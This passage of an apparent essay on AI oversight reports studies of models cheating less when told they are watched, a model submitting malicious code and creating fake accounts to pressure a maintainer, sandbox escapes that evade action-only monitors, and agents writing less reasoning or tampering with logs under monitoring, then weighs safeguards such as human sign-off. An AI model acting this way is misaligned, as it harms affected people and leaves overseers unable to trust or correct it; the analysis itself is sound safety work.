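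There is some evidence that models also act on this possibility. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious chance to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a quick experiment on one task.

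In Anthropic's own audit, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

A model can also mistake reality for a test, which may be the greater danger here. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. According to AISI (2026), in the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, though no harm resulted.

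Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause is better training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

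An AI that met a real civilisation would have more reason to make the same mistake, because its developers would have used simulations to prepare it for the meeting. They should want it to behave decently whether or not it believes the other side is real. Anthropic already asks Claude, in its constitution, to act as if the consequences may be real.

Monitoring a model as it works is also getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a second AI reads the model's actions and written reasoning to stop it before it does harm. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues find that many of the properties this method relies on are weakening, some faster than they expected.

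Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in these tests managed problems of about 6 minutes, 凤凰网 reports. In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misconduct takes long reasoning or is hard to hide. But an escape requires actions, whereas an AI could settle on a policy towards a distant civilisation without doing anything a monitor would see.

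### What people could still check

People who can't tell whether a decision was right can still oversee how the AI makes it. Five safeguards seem possible:

| Safeguard | Would catch | Would miss | Price of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judging the procedure** | Hidden assumptions, bad arithmetic, reliance on one theory | Errors that the reviewers share | Small, unless a neighbour is waiting |
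| **Barring irreversible commitments** | Locked-in demands, permanent gifts, changes to the AI's own goals | Losses from inaction | Deals and deterrents that need a binding promise |
| **Keeping early systems off the topic** | Rash commitments, harmful early learning | Reasoning that a model doesn't write down | Slower progress on the questions themselves |
| **Human sign-off** | Plans that people understand and reject | Bad plans that persuade people | Missed chances when events move quickly |
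| **Records of reasoning** | Repeated errors, changes in attitude | Unwritten or invented reasons | Almost none |

To judge the procedure, reviewers would ask what a decision depends on. In the example of favours that give the recipient 50 times what the giver loses, the AI would have to report that its answer changes if the relative correlation is below 1/50, and that reasonable estimates lie on both sides. Reviewers could then see that the figure is too uncertain to stake a galaxy on, even without knowing its true value. *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'* recommends a similar division of labour, in which early AIs do careful reasoning that people or narrow AIs can check, and people keep relying on their own moral intuitions. But reviewers can't ask about a consideration nobody has thought of. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Wei Dai, calls such neglected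 but crucial issues "illegible problems".

A ban on irreversible commitments would stop the AI from making itself stubborn, but could also stop it from committing to refuse threats. People might make exceptions for safe Pareto improvements, which should leave nobody worse off. The ban also can't stop a distant agent from predicting the AI's habits and treating them as commitments.

Finnveden suggests keeping early systems away from these questions. This would be easier if developers removed the relevant discussions from the training text, because a model that already knows the arguments may be able to follow them without writing anything down. The ban would also deprive people of help they may need. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai guesses that understanding how philosophy makes progress could take at least several decades.

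Dai also thinks that defending people against persuasion by AIs may require that same understanding. This is a serious problem for human sign-off, since a reviewer who can't follow an argument about acausal trade may approve it because it sounds fluent. Speed is also a problem because Redwood Research estimates that AIs as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people. A month's review would be like two and a half years for such an AI. A sensible rule would treat a lack of response as refusal, at least for anything irreversible. Settlers in another galaxy couldn't ask for approval, so they would need a bar on irreversible commitments built in before they left.

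Records would let people compare a model's reasons over many decisions and notice if its attitudes shifted, as Kimi's did during competitive training. Their usefulness depends on what the model writes, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching. Its agents have also tried to tamper with their own logs, though the evaluator METR found no evidence that any had managed to alter its reasoning. Records from distant settlers would arrive millions of years late, so they could only help improve the instructions for later fleets.

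### What waiting would lose

By Ord's figures, waiting 10,000 years loses two parts in a million of the region we could reach. The loss rises to about 30 parts in a million if aliens are expanding too and would otherwise meet us in 500 million years. Even then, the wait would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of ruining the whole region by more than about 30 in a million.

We could put off settling a policy on other civilisations without delaying medicine or most other things people want from AI. A long pause in AI development, which Dai thinks may be necessary, would delay those things, and people would die who might otherwise have lived. Waiting also wouldn't guarantee an answer, because no experiment can settle the questions that most need time.

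The larger risk is that a faction on Earth doesn't wait and takes nearly everything. Even a 1% chance of this during those 10,000 years would create an expected loss over 300 times the 0.003%. How long people can safely spend thinking therefore depends mainly on how reliably they can stop one another from leaving, and on whether they can do so without creating a tyranny.
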